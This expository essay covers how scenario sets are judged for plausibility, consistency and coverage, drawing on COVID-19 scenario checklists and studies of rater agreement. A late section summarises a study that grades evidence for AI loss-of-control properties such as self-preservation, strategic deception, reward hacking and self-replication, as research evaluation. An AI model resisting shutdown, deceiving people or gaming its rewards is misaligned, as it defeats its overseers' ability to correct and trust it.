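# Judging the plausibility, internal consistency and coverage of scenario sets

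## What a scenario set is and what can be judged about it

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually with the events that lead there. It is not a forecast. Governments, companies and researchers write small sets of alternative scenarios, called scenario sets, and ask how a plan would fare in each scenario before they commit to it. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, took up the practice in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). One of Shell's early scenarios had oil-producing states restricting supply. Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind when the 1973 embargo came, according to *Polyscene*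 (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026).

Not every set is this useful. A scenario may describe something that could not happen, or its parts may contradict each other. Even if every scenario is possible and consistent, the set may leave out what actually happens.

### What counts as a scenario

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, borrowed it from film after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", and reportedly liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. Scholars have complained ever since that nobody agrees on what it means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) checked this claim in *Defining scenario*. They searched a library of texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the most frequent words in them.

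The definitions had a lot in common. Together, they describe scenarios as stories or narrative descriptions set in the future, about outside forces that their users do not control. The stories should be possible and plausible, and they come in sets of meaningfully different alternatives. About 45% of the frequent words concerned the future and the outside world, 34% the qualities of a good scenario, and 21% the set. Words for difference between scenarios, such as "alternative" and "range", made up only 6%.

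Spaniol and Rowland conclude that the confusion is a myth, which is a little strong. They drew mainly on intuitive logics, the workshop-based method that grew out of Shell's work, while other schools start from preferred or probable futures. They also counted the words writers use, which doesn't show what the writers mean by them. They put "possible", "plausible" and "consistent" in the same category, although a scenario can have one of these properties and lack another.

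### Factors, states and the scenario space

Most methods begin with a list of things that could shape the future. The foresight guide from RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, advises planners to rank these by importance and by uncertainty, and to build the scenarios on those that score high on both. An uncertain item like this, which a scenario must settle, is called a factor. Each value that a factor can take is called a state.

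For example, three factors about artificial intelligence might have two states each. Progress in AI is slow or fast. The leading models are closed (outsiders can use them only through the developer) or open (anyone can download and change them). Safeguards against misuse and accidents are weak or strong. Choosing one state for each factor gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which make up the scenario space. One of them is "fast, open, weak".

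A combination, such as fast progress, open models and weak safeguards, is only the end point of a scenario. Someone still has to write the story that leads there from the present, and there are many such stories.

A fourth two-state factor doubles the number of combinations to 16, and ten such factors give 1,024. Readers cannot take in anywhere near that many, and RIVM warns that a set of more than four scenarios already needs a lot of explaining. So a scenario set is nearly always a small selection of the possible combinations, and that selection can be judged as well as the individual scenarios. In the small AI example, there are 56 ways to pick three of the eight combinations.

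### Wilson's five criteria

Ian Wilson, a writer on scenario planning, set out five criteria in 1998 that people in the field still use. Abdelwahed and colleagues restate them before turning them into software. In plain words:

- A scenario is plausible if it could happen.
- It is internally consistent if the parts it combines can hold together.
- It is relevant if it offers specific insight that bears on the decision at hand.
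- It is challenging if it contests what the organisation already expects.
- A set is differentiated if its scenarios differ in structure and are not variations on one base case.

Whether a scenario is relevant and challenging depends on its readers, so the same scenario can pass for one organisation and fail for another. Suppose a government department is deciding whether developers should need a licence to train large AI models, and its staff take slow progress and closed models for granted. A scenario in which AI transforms film-making might be plausible and consistent but would have little relevance to that decision. One with slow progress and closed models would be relevant but would not challenge the staff's assumptions.

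Whether a combination is consistent depends on how its terms are defined. If "strong safeguards" includes the developer's power to withdraw a dangerous model from use, then open models and strong safeguards contradict each other, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. That rules out two of the eight combinations. If "strong" means only that developers train and test their models thoroughly against misuse, all eight remain possible. The rest of the example uses this looser meaning.

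A reader can apply the first four criteria to a single scenario, but judging differentiation requires at least two. For example, three scenarios might all have fast progress, open models and weak safeguards, and differ only in which company leads the market. Each might be plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging, but the set would fail because all three describe nearly the same future. The department would have to replace some of the scenarios, since improving them one by one would not solve the problem.

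A single scenario can also meet one criterion and fail another. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, participants wrote an average of three scenarios each, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. These scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on the other criteria. Coherence is apparently easier to achieve than the other qualities, so it is weak evidence that a scenario is good overall.

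### Possible, plausible, probable, consistent, desirable

"Possible", "plausible", "probable", "consistent" and "desirable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A scenario is possible if no law of nature or established fact rules it out. It is plausible if what is known gives some reason to think it could happen. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) describes a plausible scenario as one with enough evidence to be called "occurrable". A scenario is probable if it is likely to happen. It is consistent if its parts do not contradict each other, whatever the evidence for them. It is desirable if somebody would want it.

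A scenario can be internally consistent but implausible. In one example, every company and government with an advanced AI model agrees next month to merge its laboratory into a single international one, which makes fast progress, keeps its models closed and gives them strong safeguards. No part of this conflicts with another. But rival firms and states do not give up their most valuable technology within a month, and nothing suggests that they are about to.

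Probability is a poor test for scenarios because each added detail lowers it. If the three AI factors are independent and both states of each are equally likely, each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. If a scenario also specifies a year, a company and an election result, each with a one-in-five chance given the rest, its probability falls to 0.1%. A rule that admitted only probable scenarios would therefore exclude almost all the detailed ones. Plausibility, as most scenario planners use the word, does not rank the scenarios in a set.

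IAMC, a consortium of groups that model energy, the economy and the climate together, keeps several of these ideas apart by flagging scenarios for three separate reasons. Some scenarios do not match the recorded data for years up to 2025, so they are impossible or have become so, often because they are old. Others need technologies to grow faster than experts generally expect, which IAMC calls unconventional but not strictly impossible. A third group relies on some practice beyond what other environmental goals allow, which IAMC calls undesirable, not infeasible. If the three flags were merged into one, modellers could no longer tell which scenarios are impossible and which are only undesirable.

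Confusing plausibility with desirability does harm. RIVM reports that when planners cross two factors to get four scenarios, everyone sometimes finds one of the four very unattractive, and it then gets too little attention. Futures that are unwelcome to the people in charge can also be neglected. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign space capabilities. According to a study by González and Heracleous, summarised by Chermack and colleagues, the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios at a retreat in 2006 and wrote their own, which reinforced their traditional assumptions. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, but in 2020 SpaceX, a private company, flew NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

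One case proves little about how often leaders get this wrong, but it does show that people can judge a scenario implausible because of their own habits of thought. Kahn and Anthony Wiener recognised this difficulty in 1967, when they wrote that most sequences of events seem plausible only because they have happened, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any" (quoted in Bradfield, 2012, *Scenario success criteria*).

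### Why coverage is a further question

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant futures a scenario set represents. Differentiation does not guarantee coverage, because scenarios can be far apart and still miss part of that range, as the AI example shows.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, closed models | in the set | |
| Slow progress, open models | | in the set |
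| Fast progress, closed models | | in the set |
| Fast progress, open models | | |

Any two scenarios in this set differ on two of the three factors, which is the highest average possible for a set of three. A factor with two states can separate at most two of the three pairs of scenarios, so three factors yield at most six differences, or two per pair. Every state (slow, fast, closed, open, weak and strong) also appears in at least one scenario. The set is excellent by these tests, but its bottom row is empty because no scenario combines fast progress with open models. The department could therefore complete the exercise without asking what effect its licence would have if anyone could download a very capable model.

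Any set of three scenarios will have some gap of this sort. The three factors give 12 pairs of states, such as "fast and open" or "open and weak". Each scenario contains three of those pairs, so three scenarios contain at most nine. The set in the table contains nine and misses "fast and open", "fast and weak" and "open and weak". A fourth scenario, "fast, open, weak", would supply all three missing pairs, although four of the eight full combinations would still be absent. Whether the extra scenario is worth the readers' time depends on how much the missing futures matter for the decision.

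Even all eight scenarios together could miss a future in which war, the supply of computer chips or public opinion was decisive, because none of the three factors concerns those things. Abdelwahed and colleagues' computer-generated scenarios for shipping through the Panama Canal had the same kind of gap. The model behind them contained no railway, so none of them could include what the shipping company Maersk did in 2024, when it moved the cargo of one service across Panama by rail. A set can therefore score 100% for coverage of the chosen factors and still omit what matters most, so somebody has to judge the list of factors as well.

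### Why the purpose of the set matters

Bradfield drew three purposes of scenario planning from many published definitions: to understand the causes that drive events, to challenge conventional thinking, and to improve decisions. Wiek and colleagues hold that quality standards for knowledge about the future can be set according to its intended function. A set's purpose therefore affects which scenarios belong in it.

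Planners can stress-test a policy with a grid that has strategic options along one side and scenarios along the other, like the one in a presentation by the decision researcher George Wright. They then ask how each option does in each scenario. The useful scenarios are those in which the policy might fail. A licence for AI developers works by controlling a few companies, so the department needs "fast, open, weak", a future nobody wants, in which those companies lose control of what others do with their models. It might also want "slow, open, strong", in which the licence could turn out to be a burden with little benefit.

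A set for public debate has a different purpose. RIVM distinguishes uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement about what is desirable. Where the disagreement matters more, it has sometimes written a single scenario that continues present trends without new policies, and used it to start a discussion about the kind of future people want. RIVM acknowledges in its guide that readers may take a single scenario for a prediction. For a debate about AI, "fast, closed, strong" and "fast, open, strong" would make a good pair. Both describe capable and fairly safe technology, but they differ on whether a few companies control it, which citizens can reasonably disagree about. Someone stress-testing a safety rule might drop one as a near-duplicate.

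The purpose of a scenario set can add a criterion for judging it. Wade and colleagues, whose study Chermack and colleagues also summarise, examined the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies had published. They looked at qualities such as plausibility, internal consistency and relevance, and added comparability because investors read these reports side by side. A company planning only for itself would not need that criterion. The companies used such different temperatures, data and assumptions that investors would struggle to compare their scenarios.

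So there is no single score for a good scenario set. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) describes research on how to ensure quality as "not prolific" and adds creativity to the list of criteria. Each of the ten cases below shows one way of judging applied to real scenarios, beginning with a checklist that researchers used on scenarios of the COVID-19 pandemic.

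## Quality checklists applied to 213 COVID-19 scenarios

In the first half of 2020, consultancies, think tanks, universities and governments wrote hundreds of scenarios about the COVID-19 pandemic. Cairns and Wright (2020), in *A reflection on the mass production of scenarios in response to COVID-19*, doubted that these would help the people affected. They thought the scenarios mostly recorded what their writers knew at the time, and that nobody was refining them as events unfolded. The scenarios also took a global view and offered little to local governments or communities. Because they addressed a general audience, they left out how powerful actors would act, such as a government ordering a lockdown, and how citizens would respond. Cairns and Wright wanted scenario writers to involve power-holders or, more simply, to help each community consider how it might react to its own dilemmas.

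Their paper was a short reflection without a systematic sample. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, applied a checklist to 213 of the scenarios. George Wright co-wrote both papers, so he was testing his own criticism. To limit bias, two raters unfamiliar with the earlier paper did the coding.

### How the sample came together

Crawford and Wright searched for COVID-19 scenarios between May and September 2020. They started from a collection at Strathclyde Business School, ran web searches that paired "scenario" with words such as "coronavirus" and "pandemic", and wrote to organisations. Some publishers had overwritten old scenarios with newer ones, so the researchers recovered the earlier versions from the Internet Archive. They found 262 possible scenarios in 64 publications.

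They then removed duplicates and anything that did not fit Spaniol and Rowland's definition of a scenario, such as numerical projections without a story. That left 216 scenarios in 43 publications. The raters later noticed that what had been counted as three scenarios in one set was a single continuous story, and that another set counted as four contained only three, which reduced the total to 213.

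Crawford and Wright's filter was lenient in two ways. They accepted a scenario as possibly plausible if it referred to real industries, organisations or people and a reader could follow its causal links. They also admitted scenarios published without alternatives.

The sample was mostly in English, and consultancies may have been more eager than others to publish scenarios because they advertise the firms' services. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research and forecasting business, alone produced 48 of the 213 scenarios (23%).

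### The eleven items and the results

In 2019, Crawford published a typology with more than 100 possible dimensions for describing a scenario project. She and Wright shortened it and, in response to Cairns and Wright's complaints, added two items on whether the writers revisited their scenarios and whether they spelled out implications for action. This produced two checklists, one for how people developed the scenarios and one for what the scenarios contained.

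| Item | What the raters recorded | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | | |
| Practitioners | Who wrote the scenario | Outsiders working at arm's length (77%) |
| Decision-makers | Whether any took part | No (88%) |
| Data collection | Desk research, group work or both | Both (46.5%), just ahead of desk research alone (45.1%) |
| Revisiting | Whether the writers came back to it | No (only five organisations did) |
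| **Content** | | |
| Quantity | Number of scenarios in the publication | Three |
| Application | General or for a specific sector or organisation | General (65.7%) |
| Value | What could happen, what people want, or both equally | What could happen (62.9%) |
| Temporal nature | One moment, a chain of events, or a mixture | One moment (85%) |
| Complexity | High or low | Low (83.1%) |
| Data | Words, numbers or both | Words (66.7%) |
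| Implications | Whether it includes actions to take | No (27 of 43 publications) |

Two raters each chose one category per item for every scenario, then met over several rounds until they agreed on every choice. The items carry no points, so a scenario cannot score, say, seven out of eleven. Crawford and Wright argued item by item which categories indicate quality. For some items, neither category is better. A scenario that describes a single moment, for example, can be as good as one that follows a chain of events, provided it goes into depth. They therefore read that item together with complexity, and found that 76% of the scenarios were simple snapshots, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points.

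By these standards, most scenarios failed on six items: outsiders wrote them, no decision-maker took part, nobody revisited them, they addressed a general audience, they were simple, and they came without implications for action. They did better on two others. Just over half involved some group work, although the groups seem to have been mostly colleagues and fellow scenario planners. Most also explored what might happen rather than what their writers hoped would happen, which Crawford and Wright count as a strength in a crisis.

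Two publishers show how profiles can differ. Drewry, a maritime consultancy, consulted Chinese port operators and wrote three scenarios for container shipping, with advice shippers could act on, such as buying from more countries as insurance. The EIU's 48 scenarios were general, and its staff wrote them largely without outside participants or definite implications for readers. Among the EIU's most frequent words were "countries", "global" and "oil", while scenarios for Minnesota's schools, which education experts helped to write, often used "students" and "staff". Crawford and Wright read this contrast as a sign that participation brings the affected people into the story. This is weak evidence, because a scenario about schools will mention students regardless of who writes it. Drewry also used a stock format despite consulting port operators. Its scenarios were an optimistic, a medium and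 a worst case, a format Crawford and Wright criticise elsewhere.

Crawford and Wright report that 7.5% of scenarios had implications for action, but they divided 16 publications by 213 scenarios. The correct share is 16 of 43 publications, or 37%, so most publications still lacked such implications, but it was a much smaller majority. The EIU's 48 scenarios also skew the results towards its own style. Without them, the share written for a general audience falls from 66% to 56%. The significance tests treat every scenario as a separate observation, although scenarios in one publication usually share their authors, method and format.

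Publications could also pass a check by doing very little. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, counts among the five organisations that revisited their scenarios, but it updated only the surrounding data and reprinted the two scenarios word for word. One publication passed the check on implications by warning that the economic impact would be considerable and that a policy response was essential.

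Crawford and Wright asked whether quality depended on the type of sponsor, but they report no test. Their sample was not well suited to one, since outside consultants were involved in 89.7% of the scenarios. All five organisations that revisited their work were consultancies or think tanks, perhaps because they could revise it without reconvening busy clients. The five publications that involved decision-makers were more varied, and included work for a state health department, a university and a chamber of commerce. These numbers are too small to show that the type of sponsor mattered.

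### Two other checklists

Curnin and colleagues built their Scenario Quality Assessment Method for crisis management. They collected criteria from the literature on futures and foresight, added creativity as a criterion, and turned the list into a procedure for judging a scenario. They then tested how closely scholars and practitioners agreed when using it, before applying it to the data it was meant for, a set of scenarios from a research project. A team that finds disagreement this early can rewrite an unclear criterion.

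People who design transport systems often lack the time to write their own scenarios and would like to use existing ones. In *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish people who make scenarios from users who adapt an existing set, and offer a checklist to help users choose. They interviewed six experienced scenario users in transport and urban planning, then ran a workshop of just over two hours with six academics. The checklist has 24 criteria, 11 from earlier literature and 13 from the interviews and workshop. It groups them by how the scenarios were made, their attributes, their content and their presentation.

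The workshop showed why users need their own checklist. One group played a local authority and the other a ride-hailing company, and each ranked the same four sets of transport scenarios. The French government's set came second for the local authority and last for the company. The local authority wanted scenarios it could adapt to its own area, while the company had no use for a set that didn't cover ride-hailing. Gall and colleagues also applied their checklist to the four sets for a company planning a driverless shuttle, and concluded that a user may need to mix scenarios from several sets.

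The table below compares Crawford and Wright's items with what Gall and colleagues' interviewees and workshop participants asked for, and adds one criterion from Curnin and colleagues.

| Where the criterion appears | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crawford and Wright, and Gall and colleagues | Who took part; number of scenarios; fit with a particular place or sector; use of both words and numbers; updating |
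| Crawford and Wright only | Presence of decision-makers; desk research or group work; exploring or wishing; one moment or a chain of events; complexity; implications for action |
| Gall and colleagues only | Plausibility; comprehensiveness; a time frame that suits the user; presentation |
| Curnin and colleagues | Creativity |

Curnin and colleagues took their other criteria from published work, so these probably overlap more with Gall and colleagues' criteria than with Crawford and Wright's. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) lists the criteria found in Amer, Daim and Jetter's 2013 review of 15 studies, in order of popularity: plausibility, consistency, relevance, creativity, completeness, transparency and importance. Creativity was therefore already in use. Plausibility and consistency are also on Ian Wilson's list but are missing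 from Crawford and Wright's eleven items, so a COVID-19 scenario that contradicted itself, or that epidemiologists would find implausible, could have had an excellent profile.

### Whether raters agree

A checklist is of limited use if the result depends on who fills it in. Crawford and Wright's raters discussed their ratings until they fully agreed. The paper does not report how often they agreed before the discussion, which another person using the checklist alone would want to know.

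The most detailed figures come from a neighbouring task. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined how experienced forecasters rated the written reasons that accompany forecasts. Across 850 pairs of raters who had each judged at least 100 of the same texts, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.33. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to a choice between high and low, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time. That sounds respectable until one allows for luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, does so with this formula:

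kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it averaged 0.12. Raters agreed 68.6% of the time, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 64% of the time, only about 4 percentage points less, since (0.686 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) ≈ 0.12.

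Raters may agree more on narrower questions. Two language models looking for predefined patterns in the texts agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. Both the raters and the questions differ in this comparison, so it can't show which of them improved agreement. Still, scenario raters would probably find it harder to agree on "complexity" than on whether a decision-maker took part.

A checklist item can also be useless even when raters agree closely on it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a ten-item rating of scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Two language models put the same scenario in the same broad band for plausibility 98.9% of the time. But the main model's average plausibility score was 4.81 out of 5, so almost every scenario passed and the item could not help anyone choose between them. Workers who rated 450 of the scenarios also gave plausibility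 a high average, 4.03. They disagreed with the model about novelty, giving the scenarios an average of 3.00 for rarity, while the model, which rated all 8,356, gave them 1.28. Whether an idea seems new depends partly on what the rater has already read, which is a problem for any checklist that includes creativity.

### What raters can tell from the text

Raters could judge Crawford and Wright's seven content items by reading the scenarios. The four process items were harder, because most publications did not indicate whether their writers had followed a structured method, and several lacked other details of how the work was done. The researchers had to email organisations and search archived web pages to fill the gaps. Someone with only the published document would often have to guess, and missing details might count against the writers. For instance, the "arm's length" category included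 authors not identified as experts, so a consultant who knew the industry well but did not mention it could have been placed there.

Every item can be defined so that coders can score it from the text alone, but the definition may then no longer match the quality it names. Wicke and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and coded the resulting 135 scenarios on five criteria. They rated a scenario high on plausibility if it drew clear links between causes, outcomes and assumptions, and 51.9% qualified. A coder can apply that rule without knowing anything about Turkey, but a scenario can then rate high even if the links it explains are false.

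### Whether a high score predicts usefulness

None of these studies shows that scenarios with better scores lead to better decisions. Crawford and Wright could not find out what effect the COVID-19 scenarios had on anyone. Gall and colleagues explain that this is usually hard because years pass between a scenario exercise and its results, many other things influence the outcome, consultants' clients keep their work confidential, and staff who took part move to other jobs. They expect better-suited scenarios to have a more positive effect on designers, but present this as an assumption for larger studies to test.

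Wicke and colleagues scored the quality of the scenarios and later checked the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios against events, finding that 44% had come true within six months. They reported that accuracy did not depend on how many forecasts a student made. They did not report whether the higher-scoring scenarios contained more accurate forecasts, although they had the data to check. That comparison would have tested only prediction, which is one of several purposes of scenarios. More recently, *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (2025) related quality to the order in which people wrote their scenarios and the number of drivers they used. This could help writers produce higher-scoring scenarios, but it does not show what readers gain from them.

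The checklist items on participation have the best support. Crawford and Wright cite earlier studies in which some working methods, such as group sessions with varied participants, left people clearer and more confident, or led them to state what they would do. *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency's review of research evaluating scenarios, finds that involving stakeholders and policy-makers makes the results more credible. Clarity, confidence and credibility may well make a scenario more likely to be used, but people can also be confident in a bad scenario.

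### How little the items cover the set

Only one of Crawford and Wright's eleven items, quantity, applies to the scenario set as a whole. The four process items concern how people produced the work, and the other six content items apply to one scenario at a time. Quantity is also a crude measure because it counts scenarios regardless of how they differ. One publication in the sample offered American universities 15 scenarios for the autumn term of 2020, and its authors admitted that many of them overlapped. Crawford and Wright criticised the overlap in their discussion, but their checklist had no item for recording it.

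Gall and colleagues mark each of their criteria as applying either to a single scenario or to the set, which at least makes users consider both. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *The topical collection on quality criteria for futures research*, go further and judge the whole set of scenarios, which they call a futures map. Their six criteria ask whether the map includes enough possible futures, includes the most important ones, covers all the facts that could shape events, does so with as few scenarios as possible, can be understood by many kinds of users, and benefits the main clients. These criteria are much closer to what a planner wants to know about coverage, but they are also much harder to score, because a rater must know which futures are important before noticing that one is missing.

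### What a rough checklist is still good for

Crawford and Wright defend checklists on practical grounds, because they give scenario writers a structured procedure that others can repeat and question. Even someone who accepts every objection about scoring could argue that a checklist makes omissions visible. For example, decision-makers took part in only 25 of the 213 scenarios. Checking this takes little judgement, so a different pair of raters would probably not have reached a very different count. A checklist is more useful before the work begins. Gall and colleagues suggest that an organisation could include their criteria in its brief when it commissions scenarios. A hospital that did so in March 2020 could have required the writers to involve its managers and set a date for revising the scenarios.

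This is a good argument for short lists of plain questions, but it is less convincing for long ones. Gall and colleagues' checklist has 24 indicators, and one of their interviewees thought 18 too many for a group exercise. A checklist also reveals only the omissions that someone thought to list. Cairns and Wright had complained that the scenarios ignored lockdowns and the public's reaction to them, and Crawford and Wright named the self-interested actions of powerful people as a mark of good content. None of the eleven items records whether a scenario includes any of these, so the 213 profiles don't test Cairns and Wright's complaint.

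## Grading plausibility by evidence in scenarios of losing control of AI

Whether a scenario could happen depends on facts outside its text, which the coders of the Syrian refugee scenarios did not check. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined such facts for a scenario that many AI researchers worry about. They identified the properties AI systems would need for it to happen and graded the experiments relevant to each.

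In a loss-of-control scenario, developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what their AI system does. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers must assess four systemic risks, and loss of control is one of them. Uuk and colleagues concentrated on systems that seek power. In theory, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these help it reach that goal. They left out futures in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

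### Eight properties and three kinds of validity

Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how people might lose control of AI to identify eight properties that an AI system would need for this to happen. They chose 19 studies that tested AI models for one or more of these properties, which gave 25 pairs of a study and a property. They favoured influential studies, so the sample probably contains too many striking positive results.

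Three of the authors independently scored each pair on three questions:

- Construct validity: does the experiment measure the property it is supposed to measure? A model that seems to know it is being tested may only have memorised the test questions.
- Content validity: does the experiment cover the whole property, or only a small part?
- External validity: would the result hold in ordinary use, with other models and other instructions?

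Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. The study then received a label based on its three scores and the direction of the evidence.

| Scores on the three questions | Study finds the property | Study finds against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly caution, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
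| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

For example, one study of whether models can copy themselves found that they fell short. That finding, together with scores of "reasonable", "caution" and "caution", gave the study the label "weakly implausible".

Further rules combine the studies of each property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study is labelled highly plausible and no study gives even weak evidence against the property. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence is weak and most of it supports plausibility. The same rules apply in reverse for implausibility. A property is speculative if the evidence for and against it is about equal, or if every study is speculative.

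| Property | What the AI system would do | Studies for | Studies against | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carry out plans on its own | 2 weak, 1 speculative | | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself and keep the copies running | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue a goal that suited its training but is not what developers wanted | 1 weak | | Weakly plausible |
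| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 weak | | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how developers reward it | 2 weak | | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist being shut down | 2 weak | | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Know what it is and what situation it is in | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 1 high, 2 weak | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Mislead people to get something | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible |

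External validity was the most common weakness. None of the 25 pairs scored "reasonable" on it, because the experiments mostly put models in artificial situations, and some gave them instructions that encouraged the behaviour. "Weakly plausible" therefore means that the tests have serious limits, not that the property is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues stress that none of their labels is a probability.

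The labels also go out of date quickly. The evidence covers models released up to mid-2025, which were already a generation old when the paper appeared. The verdict against situational awareness is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### How much depends on the rules and the raters

The labels depend little on the number of studies. Goal misgeneralisation is labelled weakly plausible on the basis of a single study, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that the behaviour in it was goal misgeneralisation. Strategic deception has the same label, based on seven assessments. Autonomous replication has two studies with identical scores, better than the score of the goal misgeneralisation study, but it is labelled speculative because their findings conflict. A reader who sees only the word "speculative" cannot tell whether two fair studies conflict or no usable study exists.

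A single vote can also change a property's grade. For both studies of replication, one of the three raters judged the coverage insufficient. If a second rater had agreed about the negative study, that study would have been classed as speculative, and the property would have risen to weakly plausible. A second such vote on the positive study instead would have made the property weakly implausible.

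Uuk and colleagues tested their results by imagining a stricter rater and a more generous one. Under strict scoring, six of the eight properties are speculative and only strategic deception remains weakly plausible. Oddly, situational awareness moves from weakly to highly implausible, probably because strict scoring turns the weak positive studies into speculative ones, which no longer count against the strongest negative study. Under generous scoring, situational awareness becomes weakly plausible, while agency and strategic deception become highly plausible. The test varied only the raters' strictness, not the rules for combining scores.

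The three raters all agreed on 45 of the 75 scores. On average, two raters agreed about 73% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues attribute the low figure to 79% of all ratings being "caution", and report 0.67 on another measure designed for lopsided ratings. The second figure is probably fairer to the raters, but a scale on which four in five ratings are the same does not separate strong studies from weak ones very well.

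### Precedents, trends and scores from a language model

Wiek and colleagues use a simpler test, which they applied to scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. They look for signs that the elements of a scenario have occurred before, occur somewhere else, or have been shown to work. If a scenario had Phoenix reusing most of its waste water, a planner could look for another desert city that already does so. The test includes historical evidence, which Uuk and colleagues' rubric leaves out. Strategic deception would probably also be rated more plausible under this test, since a laboratory demonstration shows that something can work even if the setting is artificial.

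Precedents can mislead, though. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann gives the example of horse-drawn buses, which are feasible because cities once ran them but are not plausible as public transport today. His scale runs from logically possible through physically possible, technically possible and feasible to plausible. A plausible scenario is feasible and also easy enough to imagine that we "should not be terribly surprised" if it came about. A precedent can show that a scenario is possible and feasible, but assessors still have to ask whether the conditions that made the precedent possible exist now.

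Climate scenarios consist of projections for quantities such as nuclear capacity, so modellers can check the numbers. For the next five years, the IAM Consortium (IAMC) compares scenarios with announced projects and market outlooks. Nuclear plants, hydropower and carbon capture take so long to build that a scenario is unlikely to be right if it has far more of them than companies have announced. For solar and wind power, the IAMC takes an expected range from market forecasts. From 2035 onwards, it checks whether technologies grow at rates in line with general expectations.

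A scenario that fails these checks gets a moderate or strong "feasibility concern", which is milder than the verdict on one that contradicts the historical record. The distinction is sensible because the feasibility checks only compare one projection with another. Forecasters might underestimate solar power, for example, and the checks could then flag the only scenario that is right.

Language models can also score plausibility directly. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, wanted to find policies that would reduce the harm AI does in the news media. They used short stories set in the United States in 2029. In one, an AI-curated news app shows a journalist a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight. A language model rewrote each story as if certain policies were in force, then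 scored the result for severity, for how many people it affects and for plausibility. It had the following guide for plausibility, shortened here:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts known constraints, or needs technology or regulation that doesn't exist |
| 2 | Conceivable, but the mechanism is weak or unsupported |
| 3 | Coherent, but needs several optimistic assumptions |
| 4 | Fits observed trends and realistic conditions in 2029 |
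| 5 | Nearly certain, because it already happens on a large scale |

Barnett and colleagues dropped the policies behind any story that scored below 3. This happened less than 0.1% of the time, so the plausibility check made almost no difference to their results.

The guide describes plausibility as likelihood by the date of the story, and its top score means near-certainty. Most scenario planners would call that probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question whether planners must choose between the two, and argue for a wider range of ways to combine them. A combined score may be fine for some purposes, but if a planner uses one to choose scenarios, a cut-off may remove unlikely futures along with impossible ones.

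Barnett and colleagues compared the model's scores with ratings of 18 stories by 109 US residents. The correlation was 0.616 for plausibility, lower than for severity (0.794) and the number of people affected (0.707). With only 18 stories, the true correlation for plausibility could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The human raters also disagreed with one another. In an earlier collection of 234 stories with six or seven raters each, their reliability averaged 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the model's scores were being compared with an average of widely differing opinions.

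Another problem with using this check to validate the scores is that the model and the people had different instructions. The model's guide covers mechanisms, constraints and trends. The people had only a scale from "not plausible" to "extremely plausible", and nobody checked whether their answers were well founded. A high correlation would show that the model can predict what the public finds plausible, which might be exactly what a policymaker wants to know, but not that it can identify which stories could happen.

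For comparison, Barnett and colleagues tried Claude models, which gave consistently lower scores than the model they used. This hardly affected the estimates of harm reduction, because those depend on differences between scores. But if Claude models also score plausibility lower, a fixed cut-off of 3 would be stricter with them than with the model the study used.

### Is plausibility in the evidence or in the audience?

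These tests use different definitions of plausibility. Uuk and colleagues use the term to describe the strength and direction of the evidence. Other researchers treat plausibility as a judgement that particular people make, and study how those people reach it.

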